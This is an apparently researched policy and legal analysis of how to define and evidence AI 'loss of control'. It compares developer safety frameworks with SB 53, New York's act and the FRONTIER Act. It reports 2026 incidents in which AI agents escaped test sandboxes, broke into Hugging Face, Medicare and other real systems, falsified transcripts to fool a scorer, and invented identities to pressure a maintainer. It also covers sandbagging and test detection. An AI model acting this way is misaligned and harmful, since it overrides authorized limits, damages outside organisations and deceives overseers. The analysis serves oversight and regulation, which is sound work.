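The Institute for Security and Technology has warning levels from 0 to 5 that track how widely warning signs have spread across AI systems. Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research, Level 2 isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 a consistent pattern across several deployments. At Level 5, attempts to correct the systems no longer work. Measurable harm first appears at Level 4, listed alongside widespread incidents, strategic concealment, and three or more warning signs in one case. The list does not specify whether one item is enough or all are required. If one is enough, a single minor injury could raise the warning level for AI as a whole.

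Gomez and colleagues come closer to measuring control itself when they assess whether an incident is reversible. They ask whether people can contain it, regain control, restore the affected technology, and return society to its earlier state. The first two criteria measure the size of the control failure, and the last two measure its consequences.

### Thresholds that could work

A legal test for loss of control should measure the control failure itself. Engineers can observe much of that failure during an incident, and a threshold based on it excludes trivial cases without requiring anyone to be hurt. For example, a reporting rule could apply when a model keeps acting for ten minutes after a valid stop command, or when a copy is running on a machine that the developer cannot reach and did not authorize. This rule would cover the six-hour escape and the runaway grid model, but not the unwanted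 purchase, where the user could stop the agent at any time.

The chess program would also meet this threshold, so the threshold is suitable for requiring a report but too weak to justify an emergency order. Before officials restrict a model, they should have to show a sufficient probability of serious harm, and a casualty count can reasonably define "serious". Harm that has already occurred should affect compensation and punishment, but it should not be a condition of the duty to report.

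A ten-minute limit is arbitrary, as any such number would be. An agent might do irreversible damage in two minutes, while a harmless program might hang for an hour because of a software fault. A drafter could add a shorter limit for models connected to critical infrastructure and an exception for systems that have stopped affecting anything outside themselves.

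## Capability, event or harm as the trigger for a rule

A rule that applies once a model has ignored a stop command for ten minutes comes too late to prevent that event. A legislature that wants developers to act sooner can use a capability threshold, which requires precautions once a model reaches a set level of ability in tests, even if nothing has gone wrong. A legislature can also wait until somebody is hurt, when the danger is no longer in doubt.

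Suppose testers find in March that a new model can break out of a secure test environment. In June, during ordinary work, the model breaks out, copies itself to a rented server and falsifies its logs to hide this from the developer. In September the copy shuts down a clinic's computers, and a patient dies. A rule triggered by capability would apply in March, one triggered by an event in June, and one triggered by harm in September.

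### Evidence, time and error

| | Capability | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Test results, plus a judgment about how they carry over to real use | Logs or other traces of a model acting outside its developer's or user's control | Proof of injury or damage, and of the model's part in it |
| Time left to act | Often weeks or months | Minutes to days | None for the harm already done |
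| Typical false alarm | A model that could escape but never tries | A software fault that looks like defiance | An accident that had another cause |
| Typical miss | A model that hides its ability, or whose testers fail to bring it out | An escape that nobody notices | A near miss, or harm too scattered to trace |

After an escape, the time left to respond depends mostly on how quickly somebody notices. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July intrusion, it found that its newer monitoring system would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

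The consequences of a false alarm also depend on the trigger. A mistaken capability finding can delay a whole model for everyone waiting to use it, while a mistaken report of an escape may stop one agent for an afternoon. A mistaken finding of harm makes a company pay for an accident that its model did not cause.

The developer controls most of the evidence about capability. It chooses which tests to run and how thoroughly to probe the model, so it can avoid triggering the rule by testing badly. An escape often leaves traces on somebody else's computers, and an injured person has strong reasons to come forward. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence more easily when the trigger comes later, but they have less time to act on it.

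### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the safety policies that twelve developers had published. It lists capability thresholds among the elements the policies share. The companies adopted these thresholds before any law required them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

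SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets each developer decide what those thresholds are. New York's act does the same, and the New York State Senate text allows the thresholds to have several tiers. Because a developer can be penalized for departing from its own framework, it has a reason to promise little in it.

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

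| Framework | Thresholds closest to loss of control | Count in the general definition of severe harm | What crossing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Self-improvement, at High and Critical levels | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
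| OpenAI, Governance | Three loss-of-control tiers, mostly exploratory | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | None | Published risk analysis and planned safeguards, with a delay only in some competitive situations |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness; accelerated or automated AI research | None | Stealth: periodic risk assessments. Research: a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

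### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for self-improvement when, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

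OpenAI gives a lower status to the abilities most directly connected with escape. It puts long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards in "Research Categories", which it is still learning to assess and which have no High or Critical level. If a model proves able to replicate itself, resist shutdown and gather resources on a scale that could cause severe harm, OpenAI plans to make self-replication a tracked category, but it would still have to decide what precautions to take.

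OpenAI requires a stronger argument for a model's safeguards when the model shows that it can undermine them, but only if it has also reached High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability is that testers can measure it. That is sensible for a threshold, but it can result in weaker protection against a capability that is hard to test.

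The Governance Framework is OpenAI's compliance document for California's SB 53 and the EU Code. Its casualty count refers to "fatalities", while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. The framework presents this figure as an example of systemic risk, not as the full definition. It uses the EU Code's definition of loss of control and adds evasion and some of the crimes from SB 53.

A model is in the second loss-of-control tier if it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. It is in the third tier if monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI warns that these tiers may change substantially, except where they concern self-improvement.

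OpenAI's promise to halt development is in its Preparedness Framework, but it has designated the Governance Framework as its framework under California law. If it broke the promise, it could argue in court that it had not departed from the document that the state enforces. The attorney general might answer that the promise was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, but would then have to address the act's protection for reasonable statements made in good faith.

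### Anthropic's two control thresholds

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. According to a footnote, it addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. One threshold does depend on the size of a disaster, since it covers novel chemical and biological weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

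The threshold for misaligned systems depends on how a model is used and what it can access, as well as on its ability. A model meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and deceive people. Such a model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model that falls below the threshold while answering customers' questions might cross it when helping to train its successor.

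Anthropic would consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also do so if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly gain. If more computing and better methods together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed would give two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

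Once it crosses the research threshold, the company plans to keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security projects and publish risk reports with outside review. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, but it does not unconditionally commit to meeting that standard itself.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, and this commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all its relevant competitors can already make a strong case that their own risks are under control.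 Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic defends this by arguing that if one careful company paused, the least careful developers could set the pace. The argument has some force when rivals are close behind. But it makes the response to a dangerous test result depend on what Anthropic believes about other companies' unreleased models, which outsiders would find very hard to check.

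### Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth

Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a threshold for loss of control itself. A model reaches the company's stealth and situational awareness level if it can learn about the setting it is running in and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Uncertainty therefore counts toward crossing the threshold, so a developer cannot justify doing nothing on the grounds that it does not know whether its monitor would catch the model.

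Meeting the trigger has fairly light consequences. Google DeepMind periodically assesses risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as building its own security systems. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets stricter requirements for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, or that could do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities at about the same cost. Before releasing such a model or putting it to a high-risk use internally, Google DeepMind needs a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. It can continue developing the model without one. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

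### OpenAI's response to a critical finding

OpenAI applied its own capability trigger in August 2026. After tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This threshold concerns hacking, but a model could use the same skills to escape a test environment. OpenAI warns in its description of the High level that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could weaken the company's ability to track every other risk.

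OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also imposed its strictest security requirements on work with Astra and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. The company estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors.

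Some Astra training and testing continued under the new requirements, while much other work on the model stayed paused. The Preparedness Framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so whether the company kept that promise depends on whether the new requirements meet that standard. OpenAI is the first to judge whether they do, as it was the first to judge the test results.

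OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face intrusion, so we cannot know how much the capability trigger would have achieved alone. The intrusion also raised doubts about the earlier ratings. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that experts thought the models involved might already have crossed one of OpenAI's red lines.

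One break-in does not show that a model can attack "many" well-defended systems, but a single attack might satisfy the alternative test if the target was well defended and the method was new. At the least, the developer has good reason to retest a model when it does something that resembles the capability described by a higher rating than its own.

### How well testers can measure the ability to escape

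The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped using self-replication as a direct trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought the abilities it had originally described justified stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved self-replication to its research categories in April 2025.

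The institute ran its tests in controlled settings, so 60% is not the chance that a model would escape from a real company. Suppose a real escape takes five steps and the model has a 60% chance of completing each. It would complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). With 30 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 91%. Real attempts would rarely be independent, though, because a good security team would fix the weakness after the first failure it noticed.

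Other tests are becoming too easy for the strongest models. METR estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model fails half the time. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so they no longer give a dependable figure for the strongest models.

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes replacing OpenAI's threshold with a rule that calls for a halt when METR's measure passes two months, as judged by an independent body. Two months of full-time work is roughly 330 hours, about 20 times the longest task METR can now measure reliably. Someone would have to build and check much longer tasks before the rule could work.

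The post's criticisms of the existing threshold are stronger than its remedy. It points out that OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the company's report on GPT-5.5. It also argues that about three years of progress could accumulate before the fivefold speed-up counts as Critical. The arithmetic is correct, since seven months at five times the normal pace would produce 35 months of progress. OpenAI could reply that a superhuman research agent would cross the threshold sooner, though testers would struggle to agree on what counts as one.

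Anthropic has had similar difficulty. When it revised its research threshold in July 2026, it admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revised speed-up test is not met if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would be far slower without AI, for example if AI exactly makes up for a shortage of new computer chips. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI researchers without meeting that test, although it would still cross the threshold if its models could replace all its human researchers.

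Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. This weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that breaks out of a test environment has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test, but if it stays inside, testers may have learned only that it behaves well when it detects signs of testing.

Even without this problem, a clean test record can't rule out a low rate of escape attempts. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 300 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a company that ran the model 100,000 times could see about 1,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

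Developers have some ways to allow for this. If a model deliberately underperforms on tests (sandbagging), OpenAI plans to use test methods that overcome it or to assume a cautiously high limit on what the model can do. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, so that a model should get a closer look before it reaches a critical level. To assess a model's ability to do AI research, the company can also look at how much its own work has sped up, which is harder for a model to fake than a test score.

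A "cannot rule out" standard makes the developer, who is best able to improve the tests, bear the consequences of poor measurement. But as models get stronger, testers may be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in any of them, and the threshold would then no longer separate dangerous models from the rest.

The obvious response is to apply the duty to every frontier model without waiting for a threshold. Anthropic moved in this direction by committing to a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, instead of relying only on its own assessments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as a longer-term aim. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a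 model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before outside release.

### Layering the triggers

A legislature can combine triggers, and this helps because the three fail for partly different reasons. Suppose capability tests miss 3 in 10 dangerous models and monitoring misses 4 in 10 escapes. Both would miss only 12 in 100 cases if the failures were independent, but could miss as many as 30 in 100 if the same skill at hiding defeated both. A harm rule doesn't depend on detecting the model's actions as they happen, since a dead patient or a ruined factory is itself evidence, but somebody must still trace the damage to the model.

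More triggers also mean more false alarms, so the duties should start small and grow as the evidence improves. New York's act broadly follows this approach. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would have to assess the March test result against its own thresholds and apply the safeguards in its published framework. If it was using the model internally, it would also have to send the state a summary of its risk assessment.

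The June escape could be reportable under the act's deception provision, and the March result would help the state show the required increase in catastrophic risk. The September death would be reportable in any case. The patient's family could also seek compensation under other applicable laws, since the New York State Senate text preserves existing remedies and adds the act's duties to those under other laws.

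In that lawsuit, the March test would be evidence that the developer knew of the danger. This could tempt developers to test less, and a rule based only on harm would not stop them. The duty to assess reduces the temptation, but only if someone outside the company can tell a serious test from a token one.

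## What evidence shows that control was lost

After an escape, the developer holds most of the evidence about what happened. To decide whether the developer lost control of a model, a regulator needs six facts:

- what the developer or user authorized the model to do
- what the model did
- whether its operators knew about it at the time
- whether they could stop it
- how long it continued
- whether anyone reversed the effects

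A model can exceed its authorization without escaping control, because an operator who sees it open the wrong file can stop it. Operators' knowledge matters as much as having an off switch, because the model will keep going if nobody knows there is a reason to use the switch.

SB 53 requires few of these facts in an incident report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, would also ask how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the task gave the model, how long the developer took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the developer. They point out that the current state laws are circular, because a regulator often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident shows increased risk, without the information a report would provide.

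### Four cases from 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best documented case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got onto the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

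Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI research organizations.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model broke into an organization's real systems, and three organizations were affected in total. In the most serious break-in, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15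 real systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

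Nine of the 10 runs that included an unsanctioned action used Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is about one in five of the model's 43 runs. This rate may overstate how often the model would act this way on its own, because agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left.

In the fourth case, an OpenAI model in training and evaluation had to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into a non-public part of a government system, where it ran commands, viewed internal files and credentials, and saved files.

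On June 18, an OpenAI model reached non-public statistics in a system belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's health records. OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

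Mission Local reported that Meta has also disclosed unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. OpenAI's agents had already used the German wiki as a message board in May.

### What logs, reasoning records and outsiders can prove

A complete log of what a system did and when may not show whose system it was. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to one of OpenAI's models on July 20 by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

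Some victims do not notice the incident. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected its models. Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't reported it. A regulator that relied on victims' complaints would have missed both cases.

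Agents can also tamper with the record of what they did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so a transcript could show a different command from the one the agent ran. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both findings can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record that agents cannot edit, and a regulator should ask for that record.

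Logs are poor evidence of why a model acted. For that, investigators turn to the reasoning that many models write out before acting. All three of Anthropic's models broke into real systems, but their reasoning about those systems differed a great deal:

- In all four runs involving one company, Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning eventually identified the company's system as real, and the model continued its attack.
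- Mythos 5's reasoning included the judgment that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded, wrongly, that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

In the Mythos 5 record, an accuser could quote the passage where the model recognizes a real attack, and a defender could quote the one where it dismisses that conclusion, so a regulator needs the whole transcript. Even then, a model's written reasoning is only evidence of what led to its actions. AISI could not be certain when its agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

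Outside investigators can check whether a company's account matches its records, but only on the questions and records the company lets them examine. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

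The investigators could establish far more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff knew. Their scope excluded the company's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that it had removed nothing important beyond the redactions they noted. They acknowledged that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of their drafting and editing choices but not their conclusions. An official with legal power to demand records would have less reason to worry about this, because access would depend less on invitations.

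METR has since called for broader independent investigations. According to The Decoder, these would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so no developer could include its results in a report due within 72 hours. The evidence has to be preserved until investigators can examine it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep forensic records, including model weights, according to a press account from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

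### What the operators knew and whether they could stop it

The table applies the list of facts to the four cases. The delays run from the first known relevant activity to when the operator connected its agents to an incident.

| Case | Authorized task | Delay before the operator knew | What happened to the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack test targets without internet access | 12 days (July 8 to 20) | Some credentials replaced; nobody can undo the copying of private code |
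| Anthropic's tests | Find hidden information in a simulated network | Up to about three months (April to July 24) | Repairs under way with two of the three organizations by July 30 |
| AISI's tests | Solve a hacking challenge with internet access | Up to three days (July 25 to 28) | Malicious code refused; AISI and GitHub removed what the agent left behind |
| Medicare | Research spending on medicines | About two months (June 18 to August) | No health records found to be affected; the fate of the saved files is unclear |

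The 12-day figure for Hugging Face makes OpenAI look better than it should, because its staff had seen related behavior much earlier. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, an alert led staff to agents again exchanging messages through an internal service, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level access to that service. OpenAI took the service offline and added restrictions. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents got onto the internet the next day.

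Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board in early July.

Whether a report is late could depend on who has to understand an event before a company "discovers" it. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Assuming the agents' conduct met the definition of such an incident from the start, the report was due on July 12, in the middle of the attack, if the June 27 alert counted as discovery. If discovery required someone to connect the agents with Hugging Face, the report was due on August 4. The act doesn't define "discovering",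 so a developer whose staff share information poorly could argue for the later date.

OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood the problem, but not all at once. It halted the tests shortly after investigating the July 19 alert, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work using the model family mainly responsible. On July 29 they found and shut down one more version. Stopping an agent did not remove the material it had left behind. On July 19, before the shutdown, a different model had found material from earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service.

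The attack had subsided before OpenAI knew about it. Many agents stopped early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself. This is strong evidence that OpenAI lacked reliable control during the attack. However, the attack does not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could shut the agents down.

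AISI has a better case for saying it kept control. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. However, nobody was watching the tests as they ran, so an agent had been approaching real people for up to three days.

### Whether a model evades control when it attacks the wrong target

Suppose an instructor sends an apprentice locksmith to open a practice house but gives a family's address by mistake. The apprentice who opens the family's door has not evaded the instructor. It is less clear whether the apprentice has done so after seeing the family's photographs in the hall and continuing anyway. If the instructor had locked the apprentice in the workshop and the apprentice broke out to reach the house, "evading" would be the natural word.

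OpenAI's agents resemble the apprentice who broke out. They had permission to attack a test target, but they got past the barriers OpenAI had put between them and the internet. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

The incidents with Anthropic's models mostly resemble mistakes caused by wrong information. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden information. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.

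That description fits how each attack began better than how some of them ended. Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account and publish its package. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of the behavior it wants. The company also has an interest in classifying the incidents as operational failures, which is a good reason for the outside review it is discussing with METR.

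The wording of SB 53 could decide such a case. "Evading", in the definition of catastrophic risk, describes something a model does, while "loss of control", in the definition of a critical safety incident, describes a condition without specifying who caused it. A developer that accidentally leaves a test environment open could therefore lose control of a model that hasn't evaded anything. If that model then injured someone, the developer could not avoid reporting the incident merely by blaming its own settings.

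Most of these incidents had more than one cause. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's test, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded some out-of-bounds behavior during training. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. OpenAI's choices evidently mattered a great deal, but the agents still took steps that nobody had asked for.

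In some of AISI's test runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge while staying within bounds. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still acted against real people. The mistake may have made the behavior more common, but it cannot have been the only cause.

The Medicare case avoids the problem of the mistaken target, because nobody had told the model to attack anything. The model got around the Australian government's security, but it is unclear whether it also got around any barrier set by OpenAI. The breach counts as evading control if that includes ignoring the limits of an assigned task, but it might not if evading control means only defeating the developer's restrictions. The amendment that OpenAI proposed to California avoids this question because it concerns a third party's security, not the developer's.

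### Whether the exception for tests covers the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 exempts some behavior during tests, but reporters have described this exemption too broadly. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local describes all reportable incidents as happening outside an evaluation.

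The exception applies only to the deception limb, and only in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". An injury caused by loss of control would be reportable even if it happened during a test. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exception arguably does not protect OpenAI even under the deception limb, because the company designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Their reading is better because "this behavior" refers to the use of deceptive techniques.

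KQED describes a harder case, in which a researcher in April challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had designed the test to elicit the escape, but not the additional steps. If the model had hidden those steps from Anthropic, the exception should not apply, because asking a model to escape is different from testing whether it will lie about what it did next.

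When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its agents had tried to conceal anything. The August investigations produced evidence that they had. Agents researched ways to edit or delete their transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them and disqualify cheaters. According to OpenAI, the models' reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts at deception.

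OpenAI could argue that a scorer only awards marks and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". OpenAI found little evidence that agents had tried to fool human reviewers. The state could reply that a scorer that checks for cheating is monitoring the model. Wijk and colleagues believe OpenAI had not implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat. This may not matter, because the act refers to deceptive techniques used "to subvert" controls and does not expressly require the techniques to succeed.

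The remaining condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point to the limited financial damage and the absence of injuries. The state could cite OpenAI's own conclusion that the agents' hacking abilities represent "a critical shift in the security landscape". But under the act, the manner of the deception must demonstrate the risk, and small changes to test transcripts are weaker evidence about the chance of 50 casualties than the hacking is. The state would have to persuade a court to consider the deception and the attack together. A duty to report the attack is therefore arguable but far from certain.

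### Each case under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

None of the four accounts describes a death, an injury or the theft of a model's weights, and none of the incidents caused damage close to $1 billion. They could therefore qualify under SB 53 only through its deception provision, which exempts tests. The FRONTIER Act has the same provision and exemption, but it also covers "loss of control" without requiring harm or exempting tests.

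| Case | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act, if it had been law? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable, under the deception limb | Probably, as loss of control |
| Anthropic's tests | No | Unclear; strongest for the Opus 4.7 runs |
| AISI's tests | No | Unclear |
| Medicare | No, on the known facts | Unclear |

AISI's most serious case centers on an agent's deception aimed at the maintainer of an open-source project, but SB 53 counts only deception against the model's frontier developer. According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, a developer's reporting duty covers any incident "pertaining to" its models. If the agent had injured somebody, Anthropic might therefore have had to report the event, even though a British government body was running the model.

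Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer in any unclear case could argue that it never lost control because it could have stopped the model at any time. The government could answer that the developer, or AISI in its own tests, did not know there was anything to stop. This answer is strongest for the Opus 4.7 runs, where the attack continued after the model's reasoning identified a real target and nobody at Anthropic found out until July. In AISI's tests, the three days in which nobody noticed the activity support the government's argument, but the one-hour response supports the developer's.

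The bill's 72-hour deadline would have made the most difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after making the connection, and Anthropic notified the affected organizations three days after identifying its incidents. But OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August and did not tell the Australian government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He told the hearing that it had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

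A broad reading of "loss of control" could produce many reports. According to Information Age, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents and is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The total also depends on what a developer counts. The events in AISI's case could produce 19 reports if each action counts, 10 if each run counts, or perhaps one, since AISI found that most of the actions came from a single sustained line of activity.

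### Whether anyone reported to California

No report to California's Office of Emergency Services about any of these incidents has come to light. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. An office spokesperson added that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

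Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published evidence that agents had falsified transcripts. His answer was reasonable on the facts then public. The office has had better grounds to reconsider the deception limb since August 26, but it has not announced a different conclusion.

His answer also leaves open whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the office's confidential channel for incident reports and for summaries of risk from internal use. Incident reports are exempt from the public records law, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing. The office's first anonymized summary is not due until 2027, and it may not reveal which company reported what.

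An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the attack, according to KQED, but that does not show that it filed anything under SB 53. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

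Legislators cannot easily check either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark was about the whole act. A lack of reports would also be weak evidence of a violation if few incidents meet the act's definition.

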